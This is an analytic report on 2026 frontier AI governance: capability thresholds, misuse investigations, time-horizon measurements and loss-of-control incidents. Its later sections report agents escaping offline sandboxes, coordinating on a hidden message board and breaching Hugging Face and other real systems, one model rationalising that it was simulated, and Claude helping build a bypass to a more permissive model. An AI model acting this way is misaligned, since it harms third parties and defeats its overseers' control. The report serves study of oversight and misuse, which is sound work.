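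On 18 August OpenAI reported that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models meant for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI began the two-week pause after the Hugging Face breach, which weakens the pause as evidence that thresholds change what developers do. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that "everything was paused after Hugging Face" and that OpenAI then took extra time to make the launch safe. The suspected Critical rating led more directly to the strictest security rules and to the monitoring of all Astra's tool use.

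That monitoring uses a small-scale version of the "cannot rule out" standard. When it raises a highest-priority alert, on-call staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place, and continued to hold back some smaller experiments. On 1 September it classified Astra as Critical.

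Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests building exploits for known browser flaws, but this was weak evidence. On one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different published flaw from its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it also found and used two unreported flaws.

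The best evidence came from trials on real software, in which experts supervised Astra but could not give it ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break out of a browser's protections. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the normal defences, so they asked Astra to attack the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. Starting from an ordinary user account, it also took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

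It is debatable whether this matches the wording of the threshold, which refers to "many" hardened systems, because the system card describes successes against one browser and one operating system. In tests that the security company Irregular ran for OpenAI, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the successful attacks used zero-day exploits against browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI had to extrapolate to reach "many", which is reasonable when the alternative is to wait until a model has broken into many more systems.

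OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first announcement, with safeguards against both malicious users and the model's own unauthorised actions:

- **Refusals.** Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a test of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky.
- **Restricted access.** OpenAI reserves the most advanced cyber abilities for vetted defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue, starting with a small group. In one test, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build demonstration exploits under the standard settings and 92% under Daybreak Blue.
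- **Monitoring.** Automated classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour and can pause or end a task. They work alongside the model, so it may do harm before they stop it.

Four outside firms looked for ways around the safeguards and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. OpenAI's own search found new ways to get help with exploits, and the company added protections against them. The Safety Advisory Group then made its recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decided the safeguards were sufficient.

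### The biology decision of June 2025

OpenAI had acted on an uncertain threshold before. On 18 June 2025, it announced in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected its upcoming models to reach High in biology. Its best model at the time, o3, was below that level, but OpenAI had already given it early versions of the safeguards. This let the company find problems in its filters and human review before it depended on them.

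OpenAI admitted that its assessments relied on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a biological weapon, but argued that waiting for an attack before choosing safeguards would be unacceptable. A month later it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated the model as High, although its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

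This may have been a false alarm, since the Active Site trial found no clear benefit to novices from models of that period, but OpenAI had to decide before the results came out in 2026. The decision mainly burdened ordinary users with legitimate questions about biology, who could not get detailed laboratory instructions from the models. OpenAI planned to give vetted institutions fuller access.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

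Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview without relying on a capability threshold, and its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction. Anthropic published the model's system card on 7 April 2026 and announced that it would not make the model generally available, largely because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. It instead gave access to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software.

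The argument for caution was that an open release would have armed attackers before defenders could respond. The commentator Zvi, in *Claude Mythos*, predicted "chaos" if anyone with a credit card could use the model, because it would supply exploits for every major operating system and browser. Epoch AI later found that the model's practical advantage in finding flaws was less clear than its advantage in exploiting them.

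Restricted access protects only against misuse. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) argues that policymakers should consider Mythos mainly as a loss-of-control problem. According to Anthropic's risk report, its staff were using the model heavily for coding and generating data. The company had reviewed the model's alignment for 24 hours before allowing any internal use, a step it had not taken for earlier models.

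*Behold Mythos!* recounts that in June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards and offered Claude Mythos 5 first to Glasswing partners. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that Fable 5's safeguards would send some requests to a weaker model. Dianne Penn, a product executive at Anthropic, called the release "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

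OpenAI later made a similar arrangement for Astra, giving most people a restricted version and vetted defenders fuller access. But if OpenAI had ignored its evidence about Astra, critics could have pointed to the rule it broke, whereas Anthropic could have released Mythos Preview to everyone without crossing any cyber threshold in its policy.

### Are the thresholds too vague?

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the High threshold for biology does not specify what share of novices the model must be able to help, so the share could be anything from one in 10,000 to all of them. The High threshold for cybersecurity requires "automating" attacks, so a model that made human hackers far more effective without replacing them might not meet it. The required level of safety is also unclear, because OpenAI promises only to "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

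OpenAI argues that judgement lets the Safety Advisory Group consider how sound each test was. Fixed scores also go out of date. By the time it assessed Astra, OpenAI had retired both automated tests it had used for High cyber capability, because models had saturated them.

This is a good argument for leaving test scores out of the threshold, but it does not justify vague words like "many". OpenAI could have said in advance how many systems it meant and what counted as hardened, and still chosen new tests every year. Readers could then have checked whether Astra's results met the definition.

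### Developers as their own judges

OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group. According to the same critique, neither the group nor the board would successfully oppose the leadership. The author also notes that OpenAI promised independent audits of the test results in its earlier framework, and says the company ignored that promise. The current version provides for outside testing only when OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and suitable testers are available. In August 2026, The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* reported that the US government was still working out how to review models before release.

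Anthropic faces the same objection. Its policy requires it to publish a risk discussion when it releases a significantly more capable model. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required by their RSP* argues that partners had access to Mythos Preview well before 7 April, so the discussion came late. The author considers this a violation "under most plausible readings" of the policy, but nobody outside the company has the authority to decide which reading is correct.

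The developers can reply that they let outsiders check some of their work. OpenAI published Irregular's finding about fully hardened targets, even though it is hard to reconcile with the Critical rating. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also connects the company's practices to legal requirements.

Self-assessment is most worrying when a company concludes that its model is safe. A Critical rating takes up OpenAI's time and money, so the company has little reason to invent one. Finding that a model is below a threshold saves the company money, so outsiders have more reason to doubt that result. In the same system card, OpenAI concluded that Astra did not reach High in AI self-improvement. The card reports outside tests for biology and cybersecurity, but only OpenAI's own tests for self-improvement.

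### Rewriting a framework as a threshold nears

A company that writes its own rules can loosen them when they become burdensome. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its earlier pledge to pause. According to The Next Web, it argued that the world would be less safe if one developer stopped while its rivals raced ahead. It published the new policy on 24 February, the same day it first gave its staff access to an early version of Mythos Preview. Outsiders cannot tell whether the timing was a coincidence.

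OpenAI announced its own revision on 18 August, eleven days after its warning about Astra. Some revision was unavoidable because the 2025 version required the company to halt development until it had specified safeguards for Critical models, and did not define those safeguards. The new measures were stricter than before. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but it classified and released Astra under the old one, and so decided what a Critical model required while it had one waiting for release.

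The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the competitor. These conditions limit a race to the bottom, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

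Developers have to be able to revise their frameworks, since nobody writing a rule in 2025 could anticipate everything about a model from 2026. They could make revisions easier to trust by judging each model under the rules in force when its testing began, unless the new rules are stricter, and by publishing the reasons for any rule they loosen.

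## Investigating how people misuse deployed models

After releasing a model, a developer can look for people who misuse it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all employ investigators for this work and publish reports on the cases they find. OpenAI's reports began in February 2024. Google's series, the AI Threat Tracker, also uses evidence from Mandiant, a Google business that helps organisations that have been hacked. Google can therefore find an AI-assisted attack without seeing the attacker's conversations with a model.

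### From an automated flag to a ban

Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team divides its work into steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and, where relevant, share. A biological case in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report went through all of them.

A classifier (a program that sorts requests by risk) first detected the case in May 2026, when it blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, better at spreading and at evading the immune system. Such work can help vaccine developers, but it can also produce a more dangerous virus.

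The classifier blocked every exchange about the application, so a fully automated system could have closed the case. Anthropic's staff investigated further because the application presented the researchers as civilians but placed the work at a military research institute. They found a platform that gave AI model access to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. The platform sent its traffic through American servers and used a "zero data retention" service, which hid the content of the conversations. Its developers also built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse.

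Attribution was partial. Anthropic connected the platform's users to civilian and military institutions, but it does not claim that the scientists in any of its biological cases intended harm, and it withheld their names and countries. Even the scientists may not know what their work is for. In Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, most of the thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive research.

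Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was developing the platform through ordinary subscriptions under new identities. The scientists still reached Claude through services with zero data retention.

The last steps were to improve the safeguards and share the findings with the affected AI companies and with governments. Investigators were able to learn more when the operator returned. The developers had written a test that failed if a sensitive request reached Claude instead of a more permissive model. Claude had written much of this code because the developers described it as a fix for excessive refusals.

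### Why automated flags need human review

Suppose a company has 1 billion users, of whom 1,000 are malicious. Its detector catches 99% of the malicious users and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It flags 990 malicious users and about 1 million innocent ones, so only about one flag in a thousand is correct.

If the company banned everyone the detector flagged, it would cut off a million customers to stop 990 malicious users. If staff spent ten minutes reviewing each flag, the work would take about 167,000 hours, or more than 80 people full-time for a year. Catching 100% of the malicious users would add only ten correct flags. Reducing false flags would help more, but the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in a million before half the flags were correct.

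The detector would do much better against a common kind of abuse. With 1 million scammers among the billion users, it would flag 990,000 of them and about as many innocent people, so about half the flags would be correct. Automated flags are therefore least reliable for rare threats, which include some of the most serious ones.

A company can narrow the list of flagged cases before anyone reads it. If a second check dismissed 99% of the false flags and kept 95% of the correct ones, reviewers would receive about 10,000 false cases and 940 real ones. The second check could look at an account's activity over several weeks. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a similar approach of looking for patterns in an actor's behaviour instead of judging single exchanges.

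Single exchanges in misuse cases often look harmless. A Chinese company used Claude to run fake profiles on more than 20 dating apps presented as having only human users. Anthropic found over 4,700 of these profiles talking to at least 25,000 people in two weeks, yet the instructions to Claude resembled those for an ordinary role-playing app. In another case, a Russian procurement manager used Claude for price requests and tender documents. The purpose became clear only from the manager's briefings to a superior, which explained how to avoid European trade controls.

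### Spies, students and criminals

Anthropic gives each group it tracks a number with the prefix GTG, for "generative threat group". GTG-20006 is a Russian espionage actor that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly government, military and diplomatic bodies and defence companies in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic considers its attribution consistent with public reports that link the actor to the hacking group Midnight Blizzard. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, adds that Western intelligence agencies attribute Midnight Blizzard to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service.

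Spies normally use a piece of malware until security companies learn to recognise it, and then have to build a new one. GTG-20006 automated this work with AI agents that checked whether security products had detected its malware, then altered and rebuilt it until the products no longer did. AI also helped choose targets, send deceptive emails, move through networks and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. In the email operation, people stepped in mainly to adjust the automated process.

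Anthropic concludes that "at least in theory" capable attackers can now evade detection faster than defenders can update it. The hedge is appropriate, because the report does not compare the agents' speed with the security companies'. But a threat model that relies on repeated detection to slow an attacker needs to be reassessed.

The report also describes less obvious actors. Two of the operators in a Chinese-speaking espionage group were undergraduates. One of the group's automated processes produced more than a dozen possible zero-day findings in a month, and the group used its own laboratory to confirm some previously unknown flaws. A lone French-speaking activist broke into the systems of European political organisations. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group went from one stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

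Investigators used to treat a sophisticated attack as a sign that a state or a well-funded gang was behind it. Anthropic says they can no longer rely on this. Threat models that rank actors on a scale from hobbyists to states may therefore no longer indicate what each actor can do.

### The zero-day exploit that Google found

The May 2026 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports the first zero-day exploit that Google believes a threat actor developed with AI. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second login check after a password, in a popular tool for managing computer systems. Several criminal groups had planned to use the exploit against many targets at once. Google worked with the tool's maker and thinks it may have stopped the attack before it began.

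Google has "high confidence" that an AI model helped to find the flaw and turn it into a working attack, but doesn't believe the model was its own Gemini. The script contained long explanatory comments, textbook formatting and a severity score that the model had apparently invented. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the script, but a person could have found the flaw and asked a model to write the code. Google cites the type of flaw as evidence that AI helped to find it. The tool's developers had built in a mistaken assumption about whom to trust, and language models are better than older scanning tools at spotting such errors.

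The exploit also needed a valid username and password, so it was far less powerful than the attacks in OpenAI's Critical threshold. It matters for threat tracking mainly because criminals had apparently obtained a zero-day exploit with AI and were preparing to use it widely.

### Five biological cases

The chikungunya case is one of five in the September report. All five involved working scientists, and each project had a plausible peaceful purpose.

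| Research | How the safeguards responded | What Claude contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Making chikungunya spread more easily and evade immunity | Blocked the grant application | Later, editing of research documents |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Kept the researcher on Anthropic's weakest models | Help with data analysis and study design, which Anthropic rates as limited |
| How the family of viruses that includes smallpox evades immunity | Did not block it, because the project aimed to weaken a virus | A complete grant application in about an hour |
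| Designing new molecules from animal venoms | Mostly did not block it | Help with a catalogue of venoms and a design tool |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Mostly did not block it | Research help and progress reports that kept the toxins' identities vague |

The classifiers worked on the dangers they were designed for. Anthropic had built them around a threat model that consisted mainly of novices making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, but the venom and toxin projects involved trained scientists working on new compounds. Anthropic concludes that a classifier cannot reliably judge a scientist's intent, and that developers should offer the most advanced biological help only to users they have verified.

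The cases are weaker evidence of an attempt to build weapons. *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse* (Vicens and Baptista, 2026) describes them as attempts to develop biological weapons, which goes further than Anthropic does. Anthropic presents them as evidence that researchers with links to states of concern evade its controls to do work that could serve civilian or weapons purposes, and says they don't show an imminent threat. When it examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions in those states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

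### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. Developers use it legitimately to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. In illicit distillation, a company secretly collects answers from a rival's model on a large scale, often through fake accounts, and trains its own model on them.

Anthropic attributes campaigns since February 2026 to seven Chinese companies and gives totals for five of them. The daily averages below are calculated from those totals. The averages for Alibaba and Moonshot assume activity throughout the three months.

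| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

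The other two used different methods. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax set up a reseller of American models through a shell company, apparently to collect its customers' exchanges with the models.

Other developers report similar campaigns. Google's February 2026 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes one with more than 100,000 prompts. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reports that OpenAI linked over 15,000 accounts to another.

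Google treats distillation mainly as theft of intellectual property and says it does not usually put ordinary users at risk. Anthropic also considers it a safety problem because the distilled model does not inherit the original's safeguards. Anthropic found that distillation from a leading model could help another model gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities, even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects.

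One of the campaigns directly targeted a dangerous ability, hacking. Before Zhipu released GLM-5.3, its researchers collected answers to hacking challenges from another American company's best model and used Claude mainly to grade them. They had first tried Anthropic's Fable model but gave up because its safeguards got in the way. GLM-5.3 later led Epoch AI's cyber ranking of open-weight models. Distillation may have contributed to that result, but nobody has shown how much of the model's ability came from the copied answers.

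Anthropic also has a commercial reason to emphasise this threat, since the companies it names are its competitors. Its counts measure how much these companies copied, not how much their models improved. Still, CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* notes that three American security agencies had made a similar accusation against Chinese AI companies that week.

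### The study of 832 banned accounts

Individual cases cannot show how misuse is changing overall. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) looked for trends in 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. The sample excludes banned accounts for which the researchers lacked enough detail to identify the attacker's methods.

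The researchers summarised what each account had done and matched the summaries to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. ATT&CK groups specific techniques, such as stealing stored passwords, under 14 broader tactics, such as gaining access to more accounts. The researchers recorded 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics.

Most of the activity was preparation. About two thirds of the 832 actors used Claude to develop malware, and 84% used it to help avoid detection. Only 54 used it for lateral movement, which means spreading from one machine to others inside a victim's network.

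Each actor received an AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES) from 0 to 100. The score adds up three factors: how threatening the actor is, how much the model contributed to the harm the actor wanted, and how much damage resulted or could result.

Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, because an attack fails if any of them is missing. Guru and colleagues instead wanted to know which cases most deserved a defender's attention, even when one factor was absent or unclear. In one of their examples, an inexperienced user accidentally gets a coding agent to produce an exploit that can spread by itself. Suppose each factor is scored from 0 to 10, and this case gets 0 for threat, 9 for the model's contribution and 8 for potential impact. Multiplying the scores gives 0, while adding them gives 17 out of 30. In another example, a criminal has built working malware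 but has no known victim yet, and multiplying would hide that case too.

Because the score is a sum, it cannot be read as a probability or an expected loss. A notorious actor could get a moderate score even if Claude had barely helped. The score is useful for deciding which cases to investigate first, but estimating damage requires multiplying the factors rather than adding them.

The number of techniques an actor used was a poor guide to risk in this sample. Its correlation with the risk score was only 0.27, so it accounts for about 7% of the variation in scores. Technical skill was little better, with a correlation of 0.28 after the researchers removed skill from the score to avoid counting it twice.

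The clearest example is GTG-1002, the group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. It had the maximum risk score of 100 and used 30 techniques. Dozens of medium-risk actors used a similar number, and several low-risk actors used more. GTG-1002 stood out because it connected Claude Code to hacking tools and let the model carry out many stages of the attack and decide what to do next. The technique count is the same whether someone asks for advice on 30 techniques or has an agent carry them out in sequence. ATT&CK has no entry for this kind of coordination, and Anthropic is discussing possible additions with MITRE.

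The type of technique was more informative. Actors who used Claude for lateral movement scored about 10 points higher on average than the others, and no other technique predicted the score as well. Part of this relationship may come from how the score works, since an actor already inside a victim's network will tend to rate highly for impact. Nobody has yet checked the scores against the damage the actors caused.

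The share of actors with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues see this as a sign that AI is helping attackers do more dangerous things, but they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

Better detection alone could produce the whole rise. Suppose each half of the year had 1,000 low-risk and 1,000 riskier actors. If investigators caught 300 low-risk and 150 riskier actors in the first half, the riskier share of those caught would be 33%. If better tools let them catch 300 low-risk and 380 riskier actors in the second half, the share would rise to 56%, even though the actors had not changed.

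The researchers also saw methods change in the second half of the year, with more searching for accounts inside victims' networks and more automated data theft, and less malware development and phishing. This could reflect either a real shift towards live attacks or detectors that had become better at noticing them. Anthropic could test this by running its newest detectors on stored records from the first half and checking whether the riskier share was already higher than 33%.

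The study also concludes that more actors are using AI for cyber operations. A selected set of banned accounts cannot establish that, because it includes only accounts that Anthropic caught and could describe in detail.

### Faster versions of old attacks, or something new?

In October 2025, OpenAI reported in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues, 2025) that threat actors "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and had not gained novel offensive abilities from its models. It based this on more than 40 networks it had disrupted since February 2024. In one typical case, described in OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), Russian-speaking criminals used ChatGPT to refine familiar kinds of malware.

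A month later, the November 2025 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers had moved beyond using AI for productivity gains and were using malware that called on AI to change its behaviour while running. In February 2026, Google was more cautious, saying it had not yet seen state hackers or influence operators achieve "breakthrough capabilities". The November 2026 edition, *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*, describes actors moving from simple prompts to groups of AI agents that work on their own. Google's short companion post, *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), also promotes the company's AI security product, which is a reason to read the announcement of a new era with some care.

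Anthropic's September 2026 report gives detailed cases that support the idea of growing AI autonomy. In most of the cyber operations in the report, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

OpenAI's 2026 reports stay closer to its earlier view, but most of them are about scams and influence operations, where success depends heavily on reaching an audience. In February, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) found that some AI-written posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none. The popularity of the accounts that posted them probably explained most of the difference. In June, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) rated one Chinese campaign Category One on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an influence operation spreads.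 Most of the campaign's posts drew little or no response.

The most successful operation in these reports relied little on AI-generated propaganda. In October 2026 OpenAI banned accounts belonging to Russians who ran a fake research centre in Latin America. *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated the operation Category 5, the highest of any it had disrupted so far. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) adds that much of the centre's published work was original research by local employees who apparently did not know whom they were working for.

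Much of the disagreement arises because the companies mean different things by "new". All 13,873 observations in Anthropic's study fitted techniques already in ATT&CK, which supports OpenAI's point about old playbooks. The change is that agents now carry out the steps, so one person can attack more victims, and expected losses can multiply even if nobody invents a new technique. OpenAI's October 2025 finding was therefore less reassuring than it sounded, and the 2026 cases have made it out of date for cyberattacks.

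### What investigators cannot see

A company can see how people use its own models but little of what they do elsewhere. In one case from OpenAI's February report, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. OpenAI found signs that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT only because the same user later asked it to edit progress reports.

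Attackers can also hide from the company whose model they use. Under zero data retention, investigators cannot see the content of conversations. The activist who targeted European political organisations used stolen API keys (the codes that let software use a model) for a month, so the activity appeared to come from the keys' owners.

Anthropic says that the cases it publishes "aren't typical misuse" and are the most notable and novel it has found. As Martin points out, Anthropic does not publish overall figures on the scale of misuse, so readers cannot tell how many actors like GTG-20006 there are. Developers could review a random sample of accounts each quarter and publish the share that were malicious. This would give a fair estimate for scams and other common abuse, though very rare threats would seldom appear in the sample.

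Selection effects also make it harder to judge safeguards. Only one case of misuse in Anthropic's report, a distillation case, involved the company's most capable models. Strong safeguards may be the reason, but those models were also available for only part of the period, and the people misusing them may have been better at avoiding detection.

Developers cannot directly see how people use open-weight models on their own computers. The progress reports in the Japanese case mentioned locally run Chinese models, and a Chinese defence researcher described in Anthropic's report used a self-hosted model alongside Claude. If criminals moved from Claude to such a model, Anthropic would see less misuse even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

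Even when investigators can read every message, they may not know what happened to the victims. OpenAI banned a romance-scam network that it thinks was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, but most of its evidence came from what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, and the scammers may have exaggerated their earnings to impress their bosses.

An advantage of Google's approach is that investigators who work with victims can see the damage whichever model the attacker used. But they have difficulty establishing that AI played any part. Google's case that AI was involved in the zero-day exploit relied heavily on comments and formatting in the script, which a more careful criminal would have removed.

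## Tracking AI self-improvement and loss of control

When an AI system itself causes harm, investigators may have no malicious user to look for. The harm may also begin before release, in training runs and internal tests that outsiders can't see. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes risks as "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself".

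Pre-release tests can miss these risks. Verma and Tkeshelashvili point out that Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour appeared only in monitored use inside Anthropic, after the company completed its 24-hour alignment review. A day was too short to test how an agent behaves on a long task with network access. Trackers therefore need evidence from inside the developer about how fast AI research is moving and what AI agents do during training, testing and everyday work.

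### METR's time horizon

If AI systems do more of the research that improves AI, each generation could arrive faster than the last, and developers would have less time to test it and build safeguards.

The best-known indicator of this is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task that the model should complete half the time. Length here means how long a human expert would need. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of its tasks, runs an AI agent on each task six times, and fits a curve to the results. The curve has roughly this form:

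Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model's chance of success is 50%. If b were 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of 4-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks.

A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 16 hours, and agents usually finish them several times faster. It does not mean that a model can replace two days of an employee's work, because the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and have clear goals, and the human times are for people who are new to the project.

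METR first estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2024, which is growth of a little over threefold a year. In January 2026, METR estimated that it had doubled about every 4.3 months since 2023, or grown about sevenfold a year.

The measure now has too few hard tasks to give a reliable current figure for the most capable models. When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable, and it had added no newer model by August. Of its 228 tasks, 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of those.

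If AI progress were speeding itself up, the doubling time would keep shrinking. Suppose a model's horizon is 16 hours. With a steady doubling time of 4.3 months, the horizon would reach 128 hours in about 13 months. If the first doubling took 4.3 months and each later one took 20% less time than the one before, the horizon would reach 128 hours in 10.5 months and become infinite after 21.5 months. A real trend could follow this path for a while but could not reach infinity.

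The two paths differ by less than three months after three doublings, and METR's measurements are too imprecise to show such a difference quickly. For Anthropic's Opus 4.5, the upper limit was 2.3 times the estimate, a gap equal to about five months of progress at the current rate. METR's data up to March 2025 fitted steady exponential growth much better than a curve that heads to infinity.

Self-improvement could explain the faster doubling since 2023, but so could larger budgets or the growth of reinforcement learning. UK AISI found a similar speed-up in the length of cyber tasks that models can complete alone, which has the same possible explanations. Attributing either speed-up to self-improvement requires separate evidence that AI is doing the research.

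### Research tests and the share of work done by AI

METR's set includes tasks from RE-Bench, a group of research-engineering problems designed to test whether AI could speed up AI research. Scores on tests like this could give an early warning of self-improvement, because they should rise before the overall pace of research does.

High scores on research tests would not be enough to show that AI self-improvement had begun. Automatic grading favours well-defined problems, and METR found that agents do substantially worse when someone judges the whole result. A test may also leave out choosing which experiments are worth running. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework therefore defines its Critical level for self-improvement by either ability or results. A model reaches that level if it can do the work of a superhuman research scientist, or if, for several months, it produces new generations of models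 in a fifth of the time this took in 2024.

A more direct measure is the share of a laboratory's research that AI does. It is hard to define because a model could write nearly all the code while people still choose every experiment. Developers can instead measure how much faster their staff work with AI. Failure First, a website that summarised Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, lists an internal productivity gain of about fourfold.

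Making staff four times as productive would speed up the laboratory's research by much less if computing power is the bottleneck. If a project spends half its time waiting for training runs and AI makes the other half four times as fast, the project would take 62.5% of its original time, so research would be only 1.6 times as fast.

Staff may also misjudge how much time AI saves them. METR (2026) has been working on estimates of the time saved, based on records of coding agents' work. A developer could get better evidence by randomly choosing some projects to go without AI for a few weeks. If self-improvement were under way, the projects with AI would pull further ahead with each new model, and the developer would make faster progress with the same staff and computing power.

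### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The most useful evidence on loss of control so far comes from incidents in 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the most serious one. In May and June, OpenAI was training research models it did not plan to release. Many of the agents were supposed to work alone and offline, but they found ways to reach the internet and used a shared software service as a message board.

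An internal team noticed some of this in late May. The leaders who dealt with an outage of the same service in early July did not know about the message board or what it meant. Staff rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the board, and restarted their cybersecurity tests. By 8 July the agents had made a new message board.

Agents stuck on a very hard hacking test searched for answers on outside services. Over several days they broke into dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. One agent paused, writing that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

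Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. An OpenAI security alert about unusual use of credentials went off on 19 July, and staff linked it to the intrusion the next day. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

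Besides the training pause and the new monitoring rules, OpenAI locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible. It also set clearer rules for who must respond to a warning and who can stop a run. It is expanding training that rewards models for stopping safely when a task is broken or impossible.

### Anthropic's disclosed breaches

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three breaches of real organisations' systems that this search uncovered. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

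The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of data. It recognised in all four runs that the company was real, but did not stop.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. It had reasoned that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then talked itself into believing that it was in a simulation.
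- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

The newest model behaved best, which Anthropic calls grounds for "cautious optimism", though the cases were not a controlled comparison.

Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached by then had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic's own search had also missed some records. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a fourth breach, from January, which staff found while preparing material for METR. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. A developer's first count of incidents should therefore be read as a minimum.

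Anthropic stopped its cyber tests on 23 July, the day the review began. It resumed external testing with stricter safeguards about a month after pausing it, according to The News International's *Anthropic resumes external AI model testing after security breach incidents* (2026).
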